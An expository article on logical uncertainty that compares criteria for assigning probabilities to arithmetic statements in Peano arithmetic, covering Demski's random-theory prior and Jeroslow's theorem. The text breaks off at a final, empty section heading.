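# Incompatible criteria for probabilities of arithmetic statements

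## What is asked of a reasoner that gives probabilities to arithmetic statements?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic and computation already determine, such as the truth of an unproved conjecture or a distant digit of π. A familiar example is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2013 Oliveira e Silva had checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and the Gridbach project went further in 2025. Nobody had proved or refuted it by March 2026, according to a web page of computed checks titled *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2*. What probability may a reasoner give such a statement while it stays open, and how should that probability change as the reasoner thinks?

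Mathematicians hold graded opinions of this kind and revise them without waiting for a proof. In a comment on Yuan's blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the philosopher of mathematics David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture. Morgan says that experts had no consensus about it until William Thurston worked on a broader conjecture that implies it. Most of them then believed it, although Thurston's work had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture. Some mathematicians even state a number. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 was correct. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) calls the phenomenon deductive uncertainty and names Gödel among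 those who remarked on it.

### Why ordinary probability theory leaves no room for it

One law of probability is that if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. The law is easy to follow when A is heavy rain and B is rain, but in mathematics it rules out uncertainty about any claim that can be proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a long calculation proves it, and a provable claim follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be just as certain of the digit before doing the calculation.

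Goldbach's conjecture must also have probability 1 today if a proof exists, whether or not anyone has found it, and probability 0 if a refutation exists. Philosophers call the assumption behind this *logical omniscience*, meaning that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

The usual defence of the probability laws has the same weakness. It rests on Dutch books, sets of bets that a reasoner with incoherent odds would accept but that are certain to lose money. But as Ellery Eells observed in 1990, a bookmaker can run such a book against anyone who lacks a logical fact that the bookmaker knows. A bookmaker who has computed the digit of π can take money from someone who hasn't, even if the loser has reasoned well.

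Assigning an arithmetic statement a probability of one half does not help if the rest of the theory stays the same. The LessWrong wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* shows why with a bet on whether the googolth (10¹⁰⁰th) digit of π is odd. One of the two possible answers contradicts the laws of arithmetic, and a contradiction implies everything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. A bettor who gives that answer probability one half and accepts all its consequences should therefore value the bet at at least half a billion dollars. This absurd result comes from assuming that the bettor cannot compute the digit but can draw every consequence of a falsehood.

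The philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967, and Paul Christiano in 2014, proposed relaxing the law so that it applies only after the reasoner has proved the implication. This allows for uncertainty, but it doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof. Researchers have mostly approached the problem by listing properties that good probabilities should have.

### Peano arithmetic and four forms of sentence

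Stating those properties exactly requires a fixed language and fixed axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. "First-order" means that its quantifiers, "for every x" and "for some x", range over numbers, not sets of numbers. Its axioms govern zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication, and they include an induction principle for each property the language can express. A sentence is provable if it can be derived from the axioms in finitely many steps, and refutable if its negation is provable. It is true if it holds of the natural numbers.

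Everything PA proves is true, assuming as usual that its axioms are, but Gödel showed in 1931 that some true sentences have no proof in PA. One of them is Con(PA), which expresses PA's consistency by saying that no number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's argument also applies to any consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list, so every such extension still leaves some true sentences unproved.

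The arithmetical hierarchy classifies arithmetic sentences by how their quantifiers alternate. Most of what follows needs only its two lowest levels. In the table, R is a relation that a computer can check in finite time for any given numbers.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | for every x, R(x) | Goldbach's conjecture |
| Σ1 | some x has R(x) | some even number above 2 is not a sum of two primes |
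| Π2 | for every x some y has R(x,y) | the twin prime conjecture: beyond every x lie two primes that differ by 2 |
| Σ2 | some x is such that every y has R(x,y) | only finitely many numbers of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 are prime |

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. Such a sentence is true when some number has a property that can be checked by computation, and PA can reproduce the check for that number. The negation of Goldbach's conjecture is a Σ1 sentence, so if the conjecture is false, PA refutes it. Therefore, if PA can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, the conjecture is true.

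PA may not prove a true Π1 sentence ∀n R(n), even though it proves each instance R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on by a finite calculation. Con(PA) is an example. For any particular number, PA can prove that the number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove this for all numbers.

A finite search cannot settle Π2 and Σ2 sentences either way. After any stretch without twin primes, however long, there could be another pair. Evidence about such sentences has to come from elsewhere, and its weight is hard to judge. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, whereas the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs differ by 2. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture when they heard of Zhang's result, and ask how much they should have raised it. Later work cut the bound to 246.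 According to the Chinese news report *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (凤凰网, 2026), three further announcements in the days around the start of September 2026, the last of them from OpenAI, lowered it to 186.

### Credences, their limit, and completions

P_n(φ) is the probability, or credence, that the reasoner gives sentence φ at stage n of its thinking. If these numbers approach a limit as n grows, P(φ) is that limit. P gives the credences the reasoner would have after thinking forever. No reasoner ever reaches that point, but P is much easier to study than the credences at any one stage, and most of the criteria are conditions on it.

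The limit P is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem of PA probability 1. Yuan writes the laws as three axioms:

- a trivially true sentence has probability 1;
- equivalent sentences have the same probability;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Other familiar laws follow from these axioms. Substituting a trivially true sentence for φ in the last axiom gives P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1. If PA proves that φ implies ψ, then P(ψ) is at least P(φ), which is the law that caused the trouble above. This holds because "ψ and φ" is then equivalent to φ, so P(ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ and not φ).

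A second description of coherence, often more useful, uses completions. A *completion* of PA is a consistent theory that extends the axioms and contains, for each sentence φ of the language, either φ or its negation. The set of all true sentences is one completion, but there are many others. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), one can add the negation of Con(PA) to the axioms without contradiction. One can then go through a list of all sentences and add each one, or its negation if the sentence would cause a contradiction. The result is a completion that contains a false sentence, the negation of Con(PA).

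P is coherent exactly when some probability distribution over completions yields it, with P(φ) equal to the probability of drawing a completion that contains φ. Yuan, who believes the theorem is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, states it for models, which are structures in which the axioms hold. Each model determines a completion, the set of sentences true in it. For example, a distribution could put half its weight on the set of true sentences and half on a completion that contains the negation of Con(PA). Every theorem of PA then has probability 1, and Con(PA) has probability ½. If the reasoner later accepts Con(PA), conditioning on it removes the false completion and gives all the weight to the true one.

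The discarded completion contains, for every particular number k, the sentence "k does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", because PA proves all of these. It also contains "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1". Logicians call a theory *ω-inconsistent* if it proves every instance of a generalisation and also proves that a counterexample exists. No derivation from such a completion reaches a contradiction, because derivations are finite and cannot use all the instances together. Since PA proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence, a coherent reasoner whose limiting credence in the sentence stays below 1 must be giving weight to completions of this sort.

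### Computable approximability

P is *computably approximable* if a single program, given n and φ, outputs a rational number P_n(φ), and for every φ, P_n(φ) converges to P(φ) as n grows. The program need not indicate how close P_n(φ) is to P(φ).

This is weaker than asking for a program that computes P itself. Consider a program that looks through the first n derivations in PA and outputs 1 if it has found a proof of φ, and 0 otherwise. Its output for any given sentence changes at most once, so it converges. But no program can tell in general whether a 0 is final, since it would then decide which sentences PA proves, and that problem has no algorithmic solution. (The limit in this example is not coherent: Con(PA) and its negation both get 0.)

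Garrabrant and colleagues trace the criterion to Good in 1950 and to later discussions by Hacking and Eells. The idea is that nobody ever finishes thinking about mathematics, but a machine should at least be able to carry out each step. Even this mild-seeming requirement excludes serious proposals. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) constructed a distribution with many attractive properties, but it later turned out that no program can approximate it.

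### Coherence in the limit

This criterion requires P to be coherent. Gaifman first stated the idea formally in 1964. The criterion doesn't constrain P_n at any particular n, so a reasoner can satisfy it without already being logically omniscient. The reasoner may be unsure of a theorem at stage n, as long as it eventually becomes sure.

Coherence in the limit is a very lenient criterion. Suppose a program will output some number when it runs on input 7. A reasoner could give probability 1 to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until it finishes running the program, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. Good and Hacking both looked for weaker kinds of coherence that would apply to finite stages, and Garrabrant and colleagues list approximate coherence at finite stages as a separate requirement. Conflicts that arise from coherence in the limit alone are more striking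 because the criterion is so weak.

### Gaifman inductivity

A reasoner that sees one instance after another of a true generalisation ought to come to believe the generalisation. *Gaifman inductivity*, which also goes back to Gaifman's work of 1964, requires that the reasoner's credence in a true Π1 sentence approach 1 as the confirmed instances grow to include all of them. The condition concerns the whole infinite run of instances, so the 4 × 10¹⁸ cases of Goldbach's conjecture do not oblige anybody to be certain of it.

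For a coherent reasoner it takes a simpler form. Let φ be the true sentence "for every x, R(x)". PA proves R(0), R(1) and each later instance, so each has limiting credence 1, and so has any finite conjunction of them. Conditioning on something that already has probability 1 changes nothing:

P(φ given R(0) and … and R(n)) = P(φ), for every n.

The left side can approach 1 as n grows only if P(φ) already equals 1. So for coherent P, the criterion is that P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ. Coherence alone gives false Π1 sentences probability 0, because PA refutes them. A reasoner that is both coherent and inductive therefore assigns the correct value, 1 or 0, to every Π1 and every Σ1 sentence, including Con(PA) and all the others that PA neither proves nor refutes.

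The forum post *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes* describes a hypothetical system that corroborates statements without ever relying on proofs, working level by level up the arithmetical hierarchy. The post predicts that the system would come to believe strongly in PA's consistency, if PA is consistent, and argues that Gödel's limitation does not apply to a system that only corroborates statements. However, no computable function can estimate how long convergence would take.

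A stronger condition also bears Gaifman's name, and much depends on keeping the two apart. Under the *full Gaifman condition* the probability of any universal statement, however complex, is the limit of the probabilities of its finite conjunctions:

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) and … and ψ(n)), as n goes to infinity.

In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Gaifman and Snir include an equivalent clause about "some x" in their definition of a probability. For coherent P, the full condition and Gaifman inductivity are equivalent on Π1 sentences, but they differ on Π2 sentences such as the twin prime conjecture. If the conjecture is true, PA proves each of its instances, "some pair of twin primes lies beyond x", because each is a true Σ1 sentence. The full condition then requires P to give the conjecture probability 1, while Gaifman inductivity does not apply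 to it.

In pure arithmetic, the full condition leaves no uncertainty in the limit. PA decides every sentence without quantifiers, so the true ones get probability 1 and the false ones 0. If a sentence formed by adding a universal quantifier is true, all its instances have probability 1, so every finite conjunction of them does too, and the limit is 1. If it is false, some instance has probability 0, and the limit is 0. Existential sentences follow by negation, and repeating the step covers the whole hierarchy, so P assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one.

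Gaifman and Snir intended this. Their language adds "empirical" predicates to arithmetic, for instance one that holds of v when the vth toss of a coin lands heads. Their possible worlds differ in how the tosses land but agree on all of mathematics, so they never meant the arithmetic to be uncertain. A condition that is natural for coin tosses is far more demanding when arithmetic itself is uncertain.

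### Non-dogmatism

The strict form of *non-dogmatism* requires that P(φ) = 1 only if PA proves φ, and P(φ) = 0 only if PA refutes φ. The weak form requires only that no true sentence gets probability 0, which for a coherent P also means that no false sentence gets probability 1.

The reason to avoid probability 0 comes from Bayes' theorem. If P(φ) = 0, then for any evidence E with positive probability, P(φ given E) = P(φ and E)/P(E). The numerator cannot exceed P(φ), so a reasoner that learns by conditioning can never raise the probability of φ above 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's law to the advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this demand, as applied to logic, to Rudolf Carnap, citing his 1962 version. Gaifman and Snir describe giving a consistent sentence probability 0 as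 dogmatism, because it is "an a priori commitment that no evidence can alter".

Hutter and colleagues reach a similar position from Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that probability zero means impossibility. In its strong version, every sentence that holds in some model must have positive probability. They show that this version is inconsistent with the full Gaifman condition, but that a weaker version is consistent with it. The sentence Con(PA) shows why such a clash arises in PA. It is true but unprovable, and Gaifman inductivity requires a coherent reasoner to become certain of it, which strict non-dogmatism forbids. The weak form is compatible with inductivity, because a P that gave 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood would satisfy both.

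### Seventeen desiderata

These criteria come from two literatures with different concerns. Carnap began the programme of defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language, but the fragment he considered had only names and one-place predicates, without quantifiers. Gaifman extended the idea to full first-order languages, which can express generalisations. Both assumed that the reasoner already knows what follows from what, while Good, Hacking and Eells studied reasoners who have not yet worked this out. Gaifman and Snir already connected the two concerns in 1982, when they proved that less dogmatic probabilities, meaning those that give positive values to wider classes of consistent sentences, must also be more complex to define.

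Garrabrant and colleagues combined both literatures in a list of 17 desiderata. The list adds to the criteria above calibration (about 30% of the claims given probability 30% should be true), trust in one's own future opinions, efficient running, and sensible answers to questions about impossible suppositions. Their method, logical induction, treats credences as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They report that it meets the first twelve desiderata. The thirteenth is Gaifman inductivity, and they claim that no method can meet the whole list because computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity cannot hold together. They also cite a result published by Will Sawin and Abram Demski in 2013, which shows that if the reasoner must also be non-dogmatic, the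 conflict remains even when only a very weak form of coherence is required.

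## Which of the criteria can be met together?

A probability distribution can be coherent, strictly non-dogmatic and approximable by a program, and Abram Demski described one in 2012. No program can compute a coherent P outright. No coherent, strictly non-dogmatic distribution over PA can also be Gaifman inductive, so Demski's is not.

### Why no program can compute a coherent P

A program *computes* P if, given a sentence φ and a margin of error, it outputs a rational number guaranteed to be within that margin of P(φ). Computable approximability does not require a guaranteed margin of error.

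No program can compute a coherent P. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove this in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* by turning any such program into one that computes a completion of PA, and no program can do that. It is not enough to point out that no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA. A coherent P gives every theorem probability 1, but it may also give probability 1 to sentences that PA does not prove, so computing P need not reveal the theorems.

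The construction goes through a list of all sentences of arithmetic and accepts either each sentence or its negation. Let C be the conjunction of everything accepted so far, and let φ be the next sentence on the list. The laws of probability give

P(C) = P(C and φ) + P(C and not φ),

so at least one of the two terms is half of P(C) or more. The program cannot always find out which one, because if they are exactly equal, no estimate will ever be precise enough to show it. It can, however, estimate both to within a twelfth of P(C) and accept the branch with the larger estimate. That branch has at least a third of P(C). The process starts from probability 1, so the first k accepted sentences have a joint probability of at least (1/3)^k. This bound also tells the program how small a margin it needs at each step. (Mercier and colleagues use a slightly different rule, which accepts whichever branch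 the program first confirms to have positive probability.)

The accepted sentences form a completion because they are consistent with PA. If they were not, PA would refute the conjunction of finitely many of them, and that conjunction would have probability 0. For the same reason, the program never accepts the negation of an axiom. To find out whether a given sentence belongs to the completion, one can run the program until it reaches that sentence.

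Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a program that lists the members of a completion of PA, because that completion would be a consistent extension of PA with listable axioms that settles every arithmetic statement. Gödel's 1931 proof assumed that the theory is ω-consistent, and the completion built here may well not be. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency alone is enough, so the theorem still applies.

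A one-sided guarantee is no easier to provide. Suppose a program's estimates converge to P(φ) from below, so that each is a lower bound. The same program, applied to the negation of φ, gives lower bounds on 1 − P(φ), and hence upper bounds on P(φ). One could then compute P by running the program on both sentences until the two bounds are close enough. Mercier and colleagues therefore conclude that approximation in the limit is the best a coherent P allows.

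They object that the reasoner never knows, at any finite stage, how far an estimate is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They consider such a P as useless in practice as one that arithmetic cannot define at all. They anticipate the reply that statisticians also rely on methods guaranteed to work only in the long run, and answer that statisticians usually know how fast their methods converge and distrust those that converge too slowly. This is a good objection to using such a P to make decisions. But a lenient notion of computability is useful for studying conflicts between criteria, because any conflict that arises with approximation also arises with every stricter notion.

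### Coherent distributions that a program can approximate

The simplest example uses a single completion of PA. Mercier and colleagues take it from work Solomon Feferman published in 1960. We go through the list of sentences and accept each one unless PA, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it, in which case we accept its negation. P gives probability 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the rest.

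No program can carry out this procedure exactly, because no program can determine in every case whether a refutation exists. But at stage n a program can search the first n derivations and base its verdicts on the refutations found so far. The verdict on the first sentence changes at most once. After that verdict is final, the verdict on the second sentence can change at most once more, and so on down the list. Every verdict eventually stops changing, so the program approximates P.

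This P is coherent but dogmatic. It gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, including the ones that PA leaves open, and conditioning on evidence can never change these probabilities. Mercier and colleagues improve on it by averaging several completions, which gives intermediate probabilities that evidence can change. An average of finitely many completions still fails strict non-dogmatism, though. Repeated use of Gödel's theorem yields any number of mutually exclusive sentences that are each consistent with PA. If there are more of these sentences than completions, at least one sentence is in none of the completions and gets probability 0. A strictly non-dogmatic P must therefore spread its weight over infinitely many completions.

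### Demski's prior

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), does this by building a theory at random. A *prior* is the set of probabilities with which a reasoner starts before conditioning on any evidence. Demski's original process starts from pure logic, but it works in the same way if it starts from PA:

1. Begin with the axioms of PA.
2. Draw a random sentence, using a method that can produce any sentence but favours short ones.
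3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and all the sentences kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

P(φ) is the probability that φ is among the sentences the process keeps. For step 2, Demski suggests a random grammar that picks each symbol with a fixed probability. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Hahn makes the chance of drawing a sentence proportional to 2^(−length), so each extra unit of length halves it.

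P is coherent because the process produces a completion with probability 1. If φ stays consistent with the kept sentences forever, then every draw has the same positive chance of producing φ, so φ eventually comes up and the process keeps it. If φ ever becomes inconsistent with them, then they imply its negation, which can never cause a contradiction after that, so the process keeps the negation when it eventually comes up. P is therefore a probability distribution over completions, and any such distribution is coherent. Demski's proof instead checks the laws of probability one at a time.

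Strict non-dogmatism follows from the first draw alone. If PA does not refute φ, the process might draw φ first, and it would then keep it. P(φ) is therefore at least the chance of drawing φ in a single draw, which is positive for every sentence. By the same reasoning, if PA does not prove φ, the negation of φ has positive probability, so P(φ) is below 1. Hahn gives the lower bound as 2^(−length) for every sentence that coherence does not force to probability 0.

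### How a program approximates the prior

Step 3 requires checking whether a set of sentences is consistent. No program can do this in general, but a long enough search will find a contradiction in any inconsistent set. Demski uses this to estimate P(φ) by repeated simulation. In run t, the program draws sentences until it has kept either φ or its negation. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for time t and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. The estimate is the fraction of runs that ended with φ.

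Early runs may accept inconsistent sets of sentences, but later runs do so less and less often. If the number of draws and the maximum sentence length are large enough, the ideal process settles φ within those limits with probability as close to 1 as one likes. Only finitely many sets of sentences fall within the limits, and each inconsistent set has a derivation of a contradiction, so a finite amount of searching exposes them all. Any run that searches for at least that long treats these sets exactly as the ideal process does. All but finitely many runs search that long, so the fraction converges to P(φ). But no program can work out in general how much searching is enough, so the estimates come without a margin of error.

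Demski's estimates still depend on chance, whereas computable approximability requires a definite number at each stage. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that computes such a number for a variant of the prior that draws random computer programs and adds the sentences they output. At stage n, the algorithm considers 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each and returns the exact probability, over all possible strings, that φ gets into the theory. At n = 3 there are 64 random bits, with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible outcomes. The algorithm shows that the criteria are compatible, but nobody could use it. Sam Eisenstat's variant, the subject of *An Untrollable Mathematician*, requires only that the sentences be consistent in propositional logic, which a program can check.

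Until its search finds the proof, the program treats a theorem with a long proof much like a sentence that PA leaves open. Demski sees this as an advantage because it lets the reasoner be uncertain about things it has not yet worked out. When such a sentence is a generalisation, he expects credence in it to tend to rise as the program confirms more instances, but he acknowledges that making this precise would require further assumptions about the approximation.

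### Why the prior never becomes certain of an unprovable generalisation

Let φ be a true Π1 sentence, "for every x, R(x)", that PA does not prove. The process may draw the sentence "for some x, not R(x)" before it draws φ. PA does not refute this sentence, and neither does any finite number of confirmed instances, because the counterexample could be another x. The process therefore keeps it and also keeps R(0), R(1), R(2) and every other instance, so the completion it produces is ω-inconsistent.

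An example with invented numbers shows how the credence in φ changes as the program checks instances. Suppose that only three kinds of sentence bear on φ. In every million draws, 1,000 produce φ itself, 500 produce "some x lacks R", and 500 produce a claim that a particular number lacks R, such as "17 lacks R". The first of these sentences that the program keeps settles whether φ belongs to the theory. All the claims about particular numbers are false, and the program discards each one whenever it is drawn after the number has been checked.

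| Claims about particular numbers that checks have exposed | Such claims still accepted, per million draws | Credence in φ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 1,000/2,000 = 50% |
| half | 250 | 1,000/1,750 ≈ 57% |
| 90% | 50 | 1,000/1,550 ≈ 65% |
| all | 0 | 1,000/1,500 ≈ 67% |

The credence rises with the evidence but stops at two thirds. No check can remove the remaining third, which is assigned to "some x lacks R".

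In the real prior, many other sentences bear on φ, such as stronger axioms that imply it, so the ceiling on its probability will be different. But the ceiling is always below 1, because the probability of φ's negation is at least the chance that the negation is the first sentence drawn. If the negation has length 30, Hahn's weights make this lower bound 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. The actual probability of a counterexample could be much larger, as it is in the table, but even one in a billion would violate Gaifman inductivity, which requires the credence in φ to converge to 1.

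Demski acknowledges the failure and notes that it fits the semantics of first-order logic, although it seems undesirable in some applications. First-order axioms cannot express that every number can be reached by counting up from 0. A reasoner who knows the numbers only through such axioms therefore cannot prove that the confirmed instances are all the instances, and has some reason to doubt the general statement. That reason will not convince someone who has the ordinary natural numbers in mind, because for them 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers.

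The prior also has a weakness in learning from examples, an observation Hahn credits to Paul Christiano. Suppose a reasoner using the prior is told that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated statements are true. One would expect it to give each statement a probability of about 0.9. But the random process accepts or rejects each statement with equal probability until it has rejected the permitted 10⁹⁹, which takes about 2 × 10⁹⁹ draws, and it must then accept all the rest. Statements with short descriptions tend to be drawn early, so the prior gives them a probability of about 0.5. A better method of drawing sentences than Demski's might avoid this defect, whereas every strictly non-dogmatic distribution fails Gaifman inductivity.

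### Strict non-dogmatism against Gaifman inductivity

Inductivity and strict non-dogmatism conflict over every true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove, not just Con(PA). Inductivity requires a limiting credence of 1 in each such sentence, which strict non-dogmatism forbids. The conflict does not depend on computability, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would also face it.

Adding true axioms to PA does not remove the conflict if a program can list them. For example, a reasoner that adopts Con(PA) as an axiom can be certain of it, but the strengthened theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the conflict returns with the new consistency statement. If the reasoner took all the true Π1 sentences as axioms, the two criteria would no longer disagree about any of them, but no program can list those axioms. A program can already list the false Π1 sentences by finding their counterexamples,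 so a program that listed the true ones would make it possible to decide every Π1 sentence, and therefore whether any given computation ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

One of the two criteria therefore has to be relaxed, and strict non-dogmatism is the easier choice. Beliefs stuck at 0 or 1 without a proof, which worry Garrabrant and colleagues, are a problem only when they are wrong. Con(PA) is true, so a reasoner whose credence in it converges to 1 has no error to correct. The reasoner also need not be overconfident along the way, since its credence can stay below 1 at every finite stage, as 1 − 1/n does.

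The strict form still has the advantage that it can be stated entirely in terms of proof, without depending on which unprovable sentences are true. A reasoner that cannot tell truth from mere consistency may prefer such a rule. But a reasoner that follows it can never become certain of unprovable generalisations, however much computing power it has, so we cannot use the strict form to find out what an inductive reasoner loses by being computable.

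The weak form of non-dogmatism is compatible with inductivity, since the distribution that gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood satisfies both. No program can approximate that distribution, because the language of arithmetic can define anything that a program approximates but, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, cannot define arithmetical truth. Demski's prior is approximable, coherent and non-dogmatic in both senses, but not inductive. Any deeper conflict has to involve a reasoner that is both approximable and inductive. If the conflict also involves non-dogmatism, it must be the weak form, as in the theorem by Sawin and Demski that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released in *New report* (2014).

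## Why can a coherent, computable reasoner not become certain of every true generalisation?

Garrabrant and colleagues state beside their list of desiderata that computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity cannot all hold, but they give no proof there. For any one true Π1 sentence, a program can approximate a coherent P that assigns it probability 1, by adding the sentence to PA as an axiom and running Demski's random process on the extended theory. But no program can approximate a coherent P that assigns probability 1 to all the true Π1 sentences at once. Some of those sentences describe the program's own future credences, and from them one can build a sentence that the program gets wrong however its credences behave.

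### From Π1 sentences to the whole of arithmetic

The conflict is easiest to prove for a reasoner that satisfies the full Gaifman condition, which in pure arithmetic forces a coherent P to give every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0. Demski proved this in 2013 by working up the arithmetical hierarchy from the true Π1 sentences, which have probability 1. If the Σ2 sentence "some x is such that every y has R(x,y)" is true, some particular number makes it true, say 12. Then "every y has R(12,y)" is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies the Σ2 sentence, which by coherence is at least as probable. A true Π3 sentence has the form "for every x some y is such that every z has R(x,y,z)". Each of its instances is a true Σ2 sentence and so has probability 1, and the full Gaifman condition then gives the Π3 sentence probability 1. The same two steps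 repeat for the rest of the hierarchy.

The step from Π1 to Σ2 needs only coherence. Salehi and Seraji (2015), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, state more generally that a theory that proves all true Πn sentences also proves all true Σn+1 sentences. They also show that a theory can prove all true Σn sentences without proving all true Πn sentences. The argument therefore needs the Gaifman condition again each time it adds a new universal quantifier.

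No program can approximate a P that is right about every sentence, because arithmetic could then define its own truths, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. The formula "for every k there is an m such that P_n(φ) is above 1 − 1/k for all n ≥ m" would define them, since it picks out the sentences whose limiting credence is 1. A comment on the LessWrong post *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* applies Tarski's theorem in the same way to the distributions of Gaifman and Snir, which are certain of every arithmetical truth. The same argument explains the problem with Hutter and colleagues' distribution.

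Tarski's theorem is not needed in full, however, because the contradiction already appears at the second level. The *diagonal lemma* is the theorem that lets an arithmetic sentence speak of itself. Sentences have numerical codes, and for any property of codes that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that its own code has the property. Let L be a sentence of this kind:

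L: "some m is such that P_n(L) ≤ 1/2 for all n ≥ m".

L is a Σ2 sentence equivalent to the claim that the reasoner's credence in L eventually stays at or below one half. If L is true, then P(L) = 1, so the credence eventually stays above one half and L is false. If L is false, then P(L) = 0, so the credence eventually stays below one half and L is true. The argument assumes only that P assigns the correct value to this one Σ2 sentence. No computable reasoner can therefore have the correct limiting credence in every Π2 and Σ2 sentence, even if nothing is required of it at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy.

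### What changes when only Π1 sentences must become certain

Demski responded by requiring certainty only about true Π1 sentences, a condition called Gaifman inductivity. One attraction he saw was that the reasoner would eventually become certain of the consistency of each consistent axiom system that a program can list, including systems much stronger than PA. This follows because the consistency of any such system is a Π1 sentence.

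The reasoner would also become certain of some facts about its own credences. As in the climb, certainty about true Π1 sentences brings certainty about true Σ2 sentences. For any sentence S, "from some stage on, the credence in S stays at or above 0.9" is a Σ2 sentence, so if the credence in S does settle above 0.9, the reasoner becomes certain that it does. Demski regarded this as a weak form of self-trust.

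With this self-knowledge, the sentence L nearly produces a contradiction again. If L is true, then P(L) = 1 because L is a Σ2 sentence, and so L is false. If L is false and the credence in L settles above one half, then for some m the Π1 sentence "P_n(L) is above 1/2 for all n ≥ m" is true. The reasoner becomes certain of this Π1 sentence. Since the sentence refutes L, P(L) = 0, which contradicts the assumption.

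The argument so far leaves one case open, in which the credence in L oscillates around 1/2. Suppose it is 1/2 + 1/n at even stages n and 1/2 − 1/n at odd stages. It converges to 1/2 but exceeds 1/2 infinitely often, so L is false. However, the statement "for every m there is some n ≥ m with P_n(L) > 1/2", which makes L false, is a Π2 sentence, and Gaifman inductivity does not require the reasoner to believe it.

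### Jeroslow's theorem

A reasoner whose credences are all 0 or 1 cannot use this escape, and Robert Jeroslow proved the impossibility for such reasoners in 1975. He studied models of reasoning by trial and error, which he called experimental logics. *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (Hájek, 1977) defines an experimental logic as a program that determines, for each time t and each expression φ, whether φ is accepted at t. An expression is *recurring* if the program accepts it at infinitely many times and *stable* if the program accepts it at all but finitely many. The logic is *convergent* if every recurring expression is stable, so that each expression's acceptance changes only finitely often.

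Suppose the stable sentences of a convergent experimental logic are consistent, include the theorems of PA and are closed under deduction. Jeroslow's theorem states that some true Π1 sentence is then missing from them. Godziszewski sketches a proof in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, shortened here. Let J be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the program does not accept J at infinitely many times".

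- Suppose J is stable. Then "from some time on, the program accepts J" is a true Σ2 sentence. It implies that the program accepts J infinitely often, and therefore that J is false. It cannot be stable too, or the stable sentences would contain both J and its negation.
- Suppose J is not stable. By convergence it is not recurring either, so J is true. J is equivalent to the Σ2 sentence "from some time on, the program does not accept J", so again a true Σ2 sentence is not stable.

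In both cases, some true sentence of the form "there is an x such that R(x,y) holds for every y" is not stable. If 12 is such an x, then "R(12,y) holds for every y" is a true Π1 sentence. It isn't stable either, because it implies the first sentence, and everything a stable sentence implies is also stable.

The theorem applies to Feferman's single completion of PA, so this completion must contain the negation of some true Π1 sentence. A reasoner that adopts it ends up certain that some true generalisation has a counterexample.

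Godziszewski strengthens the theorem by showing that it needs only the Π1 sentences that PA leaves undecided. Adding these sentences to PA yields the same theorems as adding all the true Π1 sentences, since PA proves the rest, and no convergent experimental logic has exactly those theorems as its stable sentences. He concludes that the undecidable sentences of arithmetic are not "algorithmically learnable", and offers this as an explanation of why people find them hard, assuming the human mind is a computing device. But his theorem shows only that no single method learns all of these sentences together. By his own account, a program can learn the theory obtained by adding to PA all the Π1 sentences provable with the help of Con(PA), and many of those are undecidable in PA.

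### From certainties to probabilities

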